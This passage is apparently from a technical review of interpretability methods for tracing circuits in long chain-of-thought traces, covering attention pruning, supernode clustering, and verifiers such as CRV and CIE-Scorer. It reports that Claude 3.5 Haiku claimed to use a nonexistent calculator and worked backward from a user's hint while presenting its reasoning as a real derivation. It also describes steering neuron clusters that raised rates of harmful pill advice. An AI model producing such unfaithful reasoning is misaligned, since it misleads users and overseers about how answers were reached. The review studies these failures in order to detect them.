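Another option is a coarse-to-fine search. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) cluster a graph's nodes into larger and larger groups. A neural network then predicts which groups belong to the circuit, and the search continues only inside those groups. They report circuits of 49 to 347 nodes that preserve 91% of a model's accuracy on modular arithmetic, and they apply the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

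These results are weak evidence that the method would help with long traces. It builds the attribution graph before clustering it, so it doesn't avoid the step that takes the most compute. Its claimed speedup is relative to testing every possible subset of nodes, which standard pruning also avoids. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out attention-head circuits and that their validation is partly circular, because it uses the same kind of ablation they used to select the circuit.

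### Pruning attention over thousands of tokens

For long texts, storing the attention patterns can be a problem even before anyone computes a feature graph. One head's pattern over 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB at 16-bit precision, and a model has hundreds of heads. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) finds the strongest attention links without computing the whole pattern. Unlike the sparse post-training described earlier, this requires no retraining.

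Their algorithm, also named Stream, adapts an existing method for speeding up attention. It divides the text into blocks of, say, 32 tokens, which is roughly a sentence. For each block of queries, it looks for the *k* blocks of keys with the highest attention scores:

1. Split the earlier text into *k* ranges of equal size.
2. Cut each range in half, giving 2*k* ranges.
3. Score each range by the largest query-key product in its first usable block.
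4. Keep the *k* best ranges and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from the second step until each range is a single block.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length *T*, so time grows as *T* log *T* and memory as *T*, instead of both growing as *T*². At 100,000 tokens with *k* = 8, each query block needs fewer than 200 scores, compared with an average of about 1,560 for a full comparison.

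The shortcut is in the third step, where one block represents a whole range. Suppose eight key blocks have true scores of 5, 1, 2, 9, 3, 1, 4 and 2, and *k* is 2. The first round compares four pairs of blocks using blocks 1, 3, 5 and 7, which score 5, 2, 3 and 4. It keeps the pairs starting at blocks 1 and 7 and discards the pair containing block 4, which has the highest score. The search works well when neighboring blocks have similar scores, but it could miss a single decisive line in the middle of an unrelated passage.

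Stream runs this search for every head, leaving the first three layers dense because their attention is more spread out. It then looks for the smallest *k* at which the model, using only the surviving links, still generates the same next two tokens. The analysis needs one forward pass if *k* is known in advance, and about log₂ *k* passes otherwise.

Rosser and colleagues tested Stream on mathematics traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. At 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, it removed 97% to 99% of attention links without changing the model's next two tokens. The masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full patterns, partly because each stored entry covers a whole block of links. Blocks that received unusual amounts of attention in the full pattern still stood out after pruning.

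In the longer traces, heads with concentrated attention favored planning, doubt and self-checking, much as Bogdan and colleagues found with their receiver heads. In shorter traces, they favored active calculation. The problem setup and the final answer received the most attention overall, but Rosser and colleagues suspect this is mostly because heads tend to attend to the start of a text and to nearby tokens. They also identified different receiver heads at different lengths and say the heads became harder to find as the text grew.

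In a separate test, Gemma 3 1B had to retrieve a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of text. Stream removed 90% to 96% of the links and kept a visible route to the fact. When the researchers set *k* to a fixed share of the text instead of searching for the smallest value that worked, retrieval of facts near the end failed in texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Each query keeps the same number of earlier blocks, but later queries have more to choose from, so the algorithm prunes the largest share of their links. This is a drawback for reasoning traces because researchers often want to explain the final answer. Rosser and colleagues propose letting *k* vary with position.

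Even with 99% of the links removed, a 10,000-token trace keeps about half a million of its roughly 50 million possible links per head. The two-token test is also lenient. If the model is halfway through copying an equation, it may be able to write the next two tokens using only the previous line. However, Rosser and colleagues found that once the mask was good enough for two tokens, the model typically recovered its entire output.

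Even an accurate map of these links is very different from an attribution graph. It shows that a head attended from one block to another, but not which features the head copied or whether they raised or lowered the answer's logit. A head can attend strongly to a block and copy almost nothing relevant from it, as the second head did in the earlier example of head loadings. The map also leaves out MLPs, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for it.

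The two methods could still work together. If Stream connected an answer to 40 of the 313 blocks in a 10,000-token trace, researchers could start their search for features at the 1,280 tokens in those blocks. They would need to check how much the excluded positions influenced the answer, since a link can have a low attention weight and still carry a large vector.

### Do small subgraphs suffice?

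All of this pruning assumes that a small part of the computation largely determines the model's output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Their graphs use whole components instead of features. Each edge is one head's contribution from one token to another, an MLP's output at one token, or the residual stream passing through a layer. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about five million such edges on a 100-token input. The researchers score each edge by the size of the vector it carries, relative to the other edges into the same node. They start at the last token in the final layer and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge they can reach until the graph has a chosen number of edges. This method resembles adaptive construction but uses a simpler measure of importance.

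They then run the model with only those edges and compare its output probabilities $\hat{P}$ with the original probabilities *P*:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{v} \left|P(v) - \hat{P}(v)\right|$$

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. If the full model gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.1, and the subgraph gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2.

A subgraph with about 0.1% of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and one with 1% reproduced 40% to 60% of the probability mass. Reproducing more than 60% took about ten times as many edges. The first edges added were mostly in early layers, while later additions were increasingly attention heads in late layers. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best subgraph, so even smaller ones may be sufficient.

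This is good evidence that a small subgraph can explain why the model ranked one token highest, at least on short inputs. But subgraphs had to be larger when the model was uncertain, and the smallest ones mostly captured shallow statistics such as how common a word is. In a reasoning trace, the tokens most worth tracing are often uncertain ones, such as a "Wait" that could easily have been another word, and these may be the hardest to explain with a small graph.

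The inputs averaged only 40 words, so the experiment doesn't show how these percentages change with length. A 5,000-token trace has about 13 billion edges in a graph of this kind. The subgraph would have 13 million edges if the model still needed 0.1% of them, but only a few thousand if it needed the same number as on a short prompt. Running the same search on traces of increasing length would help distinguish these cases.

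A single MLP edge can contain dozens of active features, so a subgraph with few edges could still be too large to read once someone divides it into features.

### What pruning loses

Taking absolute values hides the direction of an effect. In the example with f1 and f2, the logit is 6 − 2 + 2 = 6. Feature f2 lowers the logit by 2 directly, but it also supplies a quarter of f1's activation, which raises the logit by 1.5. The net effect of f2 is therefore −0.5, although its influence score is 0.35. The error node supplies 2 of the logit's 6 points, or a third, but its score is 0.20. A replacement score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the logit.

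Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. In the example, this would remove f2's direct effect and leave only its support for f1, so f2 would appear to favor an answer it counts against.

Opposing effects can also cancel before pruning begins. If one head contributes +5 from a source to a target and another contributes −5, the edge from source to target is zero and disappears, even though changing either head alone would change the target. Head loadings would show both contributions.

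Pruning can also mislead when many weak effects all point the same way. Suppose one feature adds 6 to a logit and 50 others each subtract 0.1, leaving a total of 1. A threshold that keeps 80% of the total absolute contribution retains the strong feature and 28 of the weak ones, which together add 3.2. Someone reading the pruned graph would think the evidence for the answer was about three times as strong as it was. Such small effects can come from more places in a long trace. Adding one node that records the total positive and negative contributions of everything pruned would at least show that something was missing.

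Published diagrams usually leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues show the most noteworthy parts of a pruned graph and omit "boring" but necessary ones, such as features that recognize a math problem. They deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams explain, so the completeness scores in the table don't apply to them.

Changing the pruning threshold cannot recover a feature that was never in the graph. Attribution graphs show only active features, but a model may give an answer because a feature was switched off. Lindsey and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, it may be because the "can't answer" features were wrongly suppressed, and the graph of that answer has no nodes for them.

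Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of the prompts. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

Resampled reasoning traces could provide similar pairs. If a model skips a check in one trace and performs it in another, the features active only in the second are candidates for what was suppressed in the first. The two texts must differ somewhere before the point where the check is skipped or performed, because identical text produces identical activations, and only sampling could then explain the different outcomes. Ideally the texts would differ by one sentence, since traces that diverged early would have thousands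 of differing features, most unrelated to the missing check.

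## How can many graphs be summarized?

Pruning makes one graph readable, but a long reasoning trace yields a separate graph for each token researchers examine. To find out whether a model does all its subtractions the same way, they might have to compare dozens of graphs. Looking for shared features often fails, because different features can play the same role in different graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and these features seemed to become more specific as the CLT got larger. A larger CLT reconstructs the model better, but its more specific features make its graphs harder to compare.

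### Grouping features by hand

Researchers usually simplify a graph by grouping its features into supernodes. In the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one. They have no fixed rule for grouping. Depending on the claim they want to illustrate, they group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

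The edge from supernode *s* to supernode *t* is a weighted average over the members of *t*:

$$A(t,s) = \frac{\sum_{n_t} f(n_t) \sum_{n_s} A'_{n_t,n_s}}{\sum_{n_t} f(n_t)}$$

Here *A′* is the share of a member's input that comes from a given source, and *f* is the share that comes from outside its own supernode. Suppose "say Austin" has two members. The first gets all its input from outside, including 0.6 from "Texas". The second gets 0.75 from the first member and 0.25 from outside, including 0.1 from "Texas". The edge from "Texas" is then (1 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 1.25 = 0.5. A plain average would give 0.35, because it would weight both members equally even though the second gets most of its input from the first.

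Grouping takes up much of the hour or two a researcher spends on a graph, and the labels can be wrong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels they had based only on text examples. For instance, they had mislabeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for sums that end in 5, which confuses a step in the calculation with its result.

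### Clustering by inputs and outputs

*ADAG* automates the grouping and the labelling. It uses MLP neurons as its features and traces them with RelP, the backward pass described earlier. It then measures two things about each neuron on each prompt, which together form its attribution profile:

$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{Contrib}_j = m\,\frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial m}$$

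The first is a list with one number for each input token, showing how much that token's embedding $x_i$ contributed to the neuron's activation *m*. The second has one number for each candidate output token, showing how much the neuron raised or lowered its logit.

Researchers usually label a feature by the words it fires on and the tokens it directly promotes, but these labels can miss its influence over longer distances. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Profiles should therefore suit long texts better than the usual labels. But profiles still miss neurons that act by changing attention patterns, because RelP treats those patterns as fixed.

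To decide which neurons belong together, the system compares their profiles on every prompt where both appear in the circuit:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

$C_{ij}$ is the set of those prompts, $a_c$ is the cosine similarity of the two neurons' input profiles on prompt $c$, and $b_c$ is that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. If the similarities are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.72. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, the score is zero and the method tends to put them in different groups. Spectral clustering, which finds tightly connected groups in a network, then divides the neurons into as many supernodes as the researcher chooses.

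The tests used questions about the capital of the state containing a given city. With 64 clusters, the method never grouped together neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output, whereas 10% of the pairs within clusters were opposed with k-means, a standard clustering method. Its clusters were also much more even in size, but they were not very distinct. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well clusters are separated, the method scored 0.19 and k-means 0.02. This score is based on the similarity of the same profiles used for clustering, so it can't show that the groups match the model's own concepts.

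One language model then proposes descriptions of what activates each supernode and what it promotes, and another predicts the profile from each description. The score is the correlation between the prediction and the real profile. On eight supernodes that researchers made by hand for the Texas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. The comparison favors the automatic descriptions because they were the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same score.

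Interventions on the automatically found clusters had effects that fit the clusters' labels. Llama normally answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Switching off the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" instead.

In a harder test, *ADAG* examined a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. It clustered the circuits of more than 150 variants of this prompt into 20 supernodes, then changed the activation of one supernode at a time and sampled 50 answers. Without any change, 28% of the answers were harmful.

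| Automatic label | Harmful answers, cluster off | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters contain only 13 and 23 neurons, and their attribution scores correlate with how often the variants succeed, at −0.70 and 0.71. Some of the effect may come from damage to the model, since up to 21% of the answers became incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

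The last two labels are misleading. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, although the label suggests it would make such advice more common. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice instead of reducing it. The correlations across variants also gave the wrong direction for "medication safety deflection". A pattern that holds across many graphs can therefore still mislead researchers about what a supernode does, so they have to check it by intervention.

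A more basic difficulty for reasoning traces is that two neurons that never appear in the same circuit get a similarity score of zero, which could easily happen with the different "during" features. Clustering can still join them if a third neuron appears alongside each, but there would be no direct evidence that they play the same role. Their input profiles aren't comparable either, because position 7 in one prompt doesn't correspond to position 7 in another.

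### Grouping by description or by probe prompt

Descriptions in words are easier to compare across graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) describe each feature using five texts that activate it and the tokens it affects. They then ask GPT-5 mini to sort the descriptions into supernodes. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, this method recovered a supernode for the intermediate state or country 97 times.

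Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a supernode's description, a language model picked out the one feature in ten that belonged to it 83% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. The automatic groups aren't necessarily better, because people may group features by position or edges, which a test based on descriptions can't measure. They acknowledge that their method ignores layers, positions and edges, and that its labels for arithmetic are too coarse to capture the known structure.

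Labelling costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features, so 5,000 graphs would cost between $250 and $3,000. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of short Wikipedia snippets, had another model select the ten most interesting, and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork", although the text hadn't mentioned water. Researchers could use the same kind of triage to choose which graphs of a trace to read.

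Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by running four or five short prompts that resemble the original but vary its concepts, and recording the token on which each feature's activation peaks. They put a feature that always peaks on "Texas" in the "Texas" supernode, and one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" in the "say Austin" supernode.

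Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by suppressing the supernodes for another state's city, state and capital, or some of these, and amplifying those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This changed the answer to Austin for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 using human-labelled supernodes and none using random features. On questions about painters, swaps succeeded only 19% of the time. All the prompts were short and factual, and Birardi and Paulo don't claim that the method works on long chains of thought.

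### Matching up positions in different texts

Two graphs may also use the same components at different positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) addresses this for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs. Earlier automatic methods typically summed a component's scores over all positions, so an edge that contributes 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero and drops out of the circuit. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, summing this way changed 17% of the top-ranked 1% of edges, while using different samples of the same data changed 4%.

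Keeping positions separate solves this only if all the texts line up. For texts that don't, the method uses a schema, a list of spans that every text contains. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" is the subject. In another sentence the subject might be "Black Plague", which takes more than one token. The score of an edge *e* between two spans is the sum of all the token-level edges it covers, averaged over the texts in the dataset *D*:

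$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

$f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges that *e* stands for in text *x*. If "Black" and "Plague" contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to the final position in one text and "war" contributes 0.7 in another, the edge from the subject scores 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7. The token-level scores include separate effects through a head's queries, keys and values, so attention isn't held fixed.

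Haklay and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B with three tasks: naming the indirect object, completing a later year, and resolving pronouns in sentences about people's professions. Circuits that took account of position needed far fewer edges to reproduce the model's answers than circuits that ignored it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote schemas that worked about as well as human ones when it was told which tokens mattered most to the model. Without that information, it put all four digits of a year into one span, while the human schema separated the century from the last two digits.

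Reasoning steps might serve as spans, since they already work as units for measuring how one part of a trace depends on another. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits a trace into units chosen by the user and scores how much each unit's log-probability depends on the units before it. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behavior better than those of alternative methods. By default it leaves out one unit at a time, which may underrate two steps when either can substitute for the other. It also includes no internal features.

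Large spans bring back a smaller version of the cancellation problem, since positive and negative edges within the same step can cancel. Averaging can also hide a strong link between two tokens. Walker and Ewetz score the influence of one sentence on another by averaging over all pairs of tokens. Sentences of 30 and 20 tokens have 600 pairs, so a single decisive link with a score of 1 adds only 0.0017 to the average.

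The main obstacle is that a schema needs the same spans in the same order in every text. Whole traces rarely meet this condition, because models restart, check their work and skip steps. It is more realistic to treat each step as a separate text and match its parts, such as the starting number, the operation and the number removed. Even then, "taking 3 away from 7" doesn't fit the order of "12 − 5", though "7 take away 3" does. A model may also use different mechanisms for similar steps, as GPT-2 does when Franco and colleagues change the order of the names, so averaging the graphs would describe neither mechanism.

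### Merging the graphs of two steps

In this example with invented numbers, a trace contains "12 − 5 = 7" and, some lines later, "7 take away 3 leaves 4". The table shows the main edges into the logits for "7" and "4".

| Supernode | Feature in first step | Edge | Feature in second step | Edge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Minus sign in an equation | 1.2 | "Take away" in words | 0.8 | 1.0 |
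| Starting number | Twelve | 2.0 | Seven | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Number removed | Five after an operator | 1.4 | Three counted objects | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The two graphs have no features in common, so comparing them feature by feature gives six unrelated edges. After the features are grouped into supernodes, both graphs have the same three edges. With 40 subtractions, there could be 120 features but still only three supernodes. A subtraction that lacked one of the usual edges would then stand out as a possible mistake.

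Descriptions would probably be enough to group the minus sign with "take away". But "twelve" and "seven" are different numbers in the same role, so grouping them also depends on matching up the parts of the two steps.

The merged graph leaves out the order of events. The second step starts from the "7" that the first step produced, but the averages don't show this. We could add an edge from "answer" to "starting number", but the graph would then contain a loop, and a reader couldn't tell which calculation came first or how many times the model repeated the loop.

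Merging can also create paths that never existed. Suppose that in one step, subtraction features activate "check the result" features, which have no further effect. In another step, something else activates the "check the result" features, and they promote "Wait". The merged graph has a path from subtraction to "Wait", although neither original graph does. Labelling every edge with the steps it came from would expose the false path and preserve the order of the steps, but it would make the graph busier.

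### Weights that apply to every input

Global weights offer a way to avoid merging graphs. They describe how strongly one feature can affect another on any input, so a single map could in principle cover every step. For CLT features, Ameisen and colleagues take the vectors that the source feature *s* writes between its own layer and that of the target *t*, add them up, and compute the dot product with the target's encoder vector:

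$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The problem is interference, which arises because millions of features share the same residual stream. Nearly every pair of features has some weight between them, including pairs that never fire together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, many had no clear relation to games. Even among the largest one in a million positive weights sampled from the 18-layer model, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

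They therefore multiply each weight by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

If a source has a weight of 2.0 to a target it never fires with, the adjusted weight is zero. If it has a weight of 0.5 to another target, and its activation averages 3 when that target is active, the adjusted weight is 1.5. This adjustment made the list for the game feature much easier to interpret. But some weights that were close to zero became large, so the result depends heavily on which features occur together. The adjustment also misses suppression, because a feature that always keeps another one silent never fires with it, and the adjusted weight is zero however strong the effect.

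Restricting the map to a narrow subject works better. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, and most connections then made sense. For example, features for adding 6 and 9 fed features for sums that end in 5. Researchers could similarly restrict the map to the features active in one trace, although those would cover much more varied material.

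These weights cover only the part of an edge that stays at one position and leave out attention, which changes with the input. Researchers could compute a separate weight for each head, but they would still need to know when the head attends and which heads pass information on to others. The connections between steps in a reasoning trace all cross positions, so the map omits them.

### Tests on one long trace

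None of this work reports a test on the graphs of a single long trace. The inputs range from one sentence to a short paragraph. *GraphGhost*, described earlier, merges the graphs of one trace, but it joins them by token and doesn't group features by role. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) trains a classifier on statistics from its step-level graphs.

Researchers could run a small test by picking a trace with 40 similar steps, forming supernodes from the graphs of 20 of them, and checking whether those supernodes predict the effects of interventions on the other 20. Labelling all 40 graphs would cost about $24, at 60 cents each. Building them would take about 13 hours on one GPU at 20 minutes per graph, the time Yang and colleagues needed for an image question. It would take longer if the steps came late in the trace.

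## What has circuit tracing found in reasoning steps?

Several studies have traced individual reasoning steps, though only in shorter traces. They test whether a model reached a step the way its written reasoning describes, and whether the graph of a wrong step differs from that of a correct one.

### Three ways of arriving at a number

Lindsey and colleagues compared three short calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph shows that the model computed the square root of 64, which matches what it wrote.

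In another example, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, although it didn't have one. The graph contains no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. This conclusion is less secure because the graph is incomplete and may have missed a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model might, for example, favor certain digits because cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

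In the last case, the model needed to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The graph shows the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, but its written reasoning presents 0.8 as the cosine and derives the answer from it. The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so someone checking only the number would have found a fairly small error and no hint of where it came from.

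Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation on the original model. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When they varied the number the user suggested, the model's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at that number. On the square-root problem, its responses sometimes included second-guessing but always reached the correct answer.

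Varying the hint is the more convincing test because it doesn't depend on the transcoder. Researchers could have learned that the hint determines the answer without a graph, but they needed the graph to discover that it does so through a division by 5, which the model never mentioned.

These are easy conditions for circuit tracing because the written solutions are only a few lines long and the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find. In a long trace, the hint could be thousands of tokens back, and the number derived from it could be one of hundreds. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features related to sycophancy or to using hints are responsible, and QK attribution could test this.

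### One graph per reasoning step

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* looks for signs of error across many graphs. Researchers at Meta and the University of Edinburgh developed its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They chose an ordinary instruction-following model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, because reasoning models search and backtrack, which can obscure the computation behind a single step.

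They replaced each of the model's MLPs with a transcoder that has 131,072 features and keeps 128 active at each token. For every reasoning step, they built one graph at the step's last token, tracing at most 4,096 features, and pruned it to about 80% of the influence. They then reduced each graph to a list of numbers of three kinds:

- overall statistics, such as how many features remain and how confident the model is in its next token
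- the activations and influence of the features, and how many are active in each layer
- the shape of the graph, such as how densely connected it is and how short the shortest path is from an input token to a logit

A classifier built from many small decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

The researchers had the model evaluate Boolean and arithmetic expressions with 3 to 10 operators and solve grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. For the expressions, a program also checked each step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two checks agreed. They also left out all steps after the first mistake in a trace, because it is unclear whether correct arithmetic on a wrong number should count as correct.

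The main score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%. The researchers compared CRV with ten methods that use only the model's output probabilities or hidden states.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Wrong steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
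| AUROC, CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| AUROC, best other method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones | 79% | 37% | 80% |

CRV did best on all three tasks, so the graphs contain information about errors that the simpler methods missed. But it would make a poor error detector, because wrong steps are rare. Of 1,000 arithmetic steps, about 12 would be wrong, and to catch 11 of them CRV would also flag about 366 correct steps. The researchers present it as a scientific instrument and say it takes orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler methods.

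The shape of the graph mattered least. On arithmetic, removing the shape statistics lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the features' activations and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, scored 89.5% on arithmetic and 73.8% on GSM8K, where it beat the decision trees. Much of the signal therefore comes from how active and influential the features are, and less from how they are connected.

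CRV's signs of error also don't carry over well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, below the best method that uses no graphs. One trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on Boolean expressions, slightly worse than guessing. One trained on all three tasks did much better, scoring 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on GSM8K. The classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error, but it needs labelled examples of each. It would need many examples to handle a long trace that mixes algebra, counting and planning in words.

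The earlier worry that transcoders trained on ordinary text may do badly on reasoning may not apply to short worked solutions. When the researchers continued training their transcoders on chat conversations, the AUROC changed by less than two percentage points on every task. The worry remains for long reasoning traces, which are quite different from chat conversations.

### From predicting a mistake to explaining it

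CRV's classifier can flag a wrong step without anyone learning what went wrong. The numbers it uses don't include what any feature represents.

Another problem is where the graph is built. A graph built at the last token of a step explains the model's prediction of the first token after the step. If the step ends in a wrong number, the graph may show how the model responds to that number but not where the number came from, as in the pen example.

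*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses two case studies to look for the causes of reasoning errors. In one, the model had to evaluate (7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)). It added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7 first. CRV, the paper's method for detecting errors, flagged this step, partly because a multiplication feature in the last layer was unusually active. When the researchers reran the model with this feature held at zero, it added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147.

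In the other case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 * 9)). It treated the minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and got −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply −1 by 41 instead, which gave the correct answer of −41.

These interventions show that the features affected which operation the model chose, but they provide less evidence about why it chose wrongly. A last-layer feature has no later layers to influence, so it can only change the probabilities of the next token. Holding it at zero mainly makes the model less likely to write "Multiply", which leaves adding as the obvious alternative. A useful comparison would be to block the word "Multiply" at that point. If the model recovers just as often, finding the feature has added little.

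A fuller explanation would trace what activated the multiplication feature too early. The researchers call their work a proof of concept and don't report how often such corrections succeed.

### Comparing circuits with written sentences

Whether a reasoning step is correct doesn't determine whether it accurately describes how the model reached it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* presents CIE-Scorer, a detector for reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached its conclusions. CIE-Scorer uses the same Llama model and transcoders as CRV but gives one verdict for a whole trace.

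To keep the graphs small, CIE-Scorer first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It measures the entropy of the model's prediction at every token, which is high when the model is unsure what to write, and discards the tokens with the lowest entropy. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. The token's necessity score is

$$N = \lambda\,D_{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{traj}}$$

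where $D_{\text{sent}}$ is the change in the sentence's meaning, as measured by a separate text encoder, and $D_{\text{traj}}$ is the change in the model's predictions after the sentence. The final importance score combines necessity with entropy *H*, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1:

$$I = \tilde{N}\,(1 + \beta \tilde{H})$$

With β at 0.5, as in the experiments, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.2 scores 0.88, while one with a necessity of 0.3 and an entropy of 1 scores 0.45. A high-entropy token therefore still ranks low if replacing it changes little.

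CIE-Scorer keeps the highest-scoring tokens and builds a graph from the last of them, including only features at the selected tokens. A neural network turns this graph into a vector that represents the internal computation behind the sentence. To represent the written sentence itself, the method averages the model's layer 15 hidden states over the sentence, and a second small network converts the average into a comparable vector.

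Each trace then has an internal and an external graph with sentences as nodes. The detector measures how badly the two match with the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,\big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert X_1(i) - X_2(k)\rVert^2\right] \pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here π pairs up sentences across the two graphs, *X* holds the sentence vectors, and *A* holds the strengths of the links between sentences. The distance is large if even the best pairing matches sentences whose vectors or links differ. Training makes the distance small for traces labelled faithful and large for traces labelled unfaithful.

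The table gives the accuracy on four sets of questions, about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology.

| | LogicQA | TruthfulQA | AQuA | HLE-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| CRV | Out of memory | 68.0% | 63.0% | Out of memory |
| Best method without circuits | 57.5% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 70.2% |

Selecting which tokens to trace improves accuracy and reduces computation. Average accuracy was 75.5% with the full method, 69.0% with necessity scores alone and 65.5% with entropy alone. CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half as much peak memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets with an 80 GB GPU, even though the traces came from an ordinary instruction-following model.

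The accuracy figures measure agreement with human annotators, who looked for signs in the text that the model had made up its reasoning after choosing an answer, or that the steps didn't really support the answer. If a model works backward from a hint so smoothly that annotators label the trace faithful, a detector that flags it is marked wrong. The cosine calculation could easily be such a case.

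The distance isn't an independent measurement of unfaithfulness either. CIE-Scorer learns it from the same kind of labels, and both sides of the comparison come from the model's activations. The hidden states that represent the written reasoning may contain information that no reader could get from the words.

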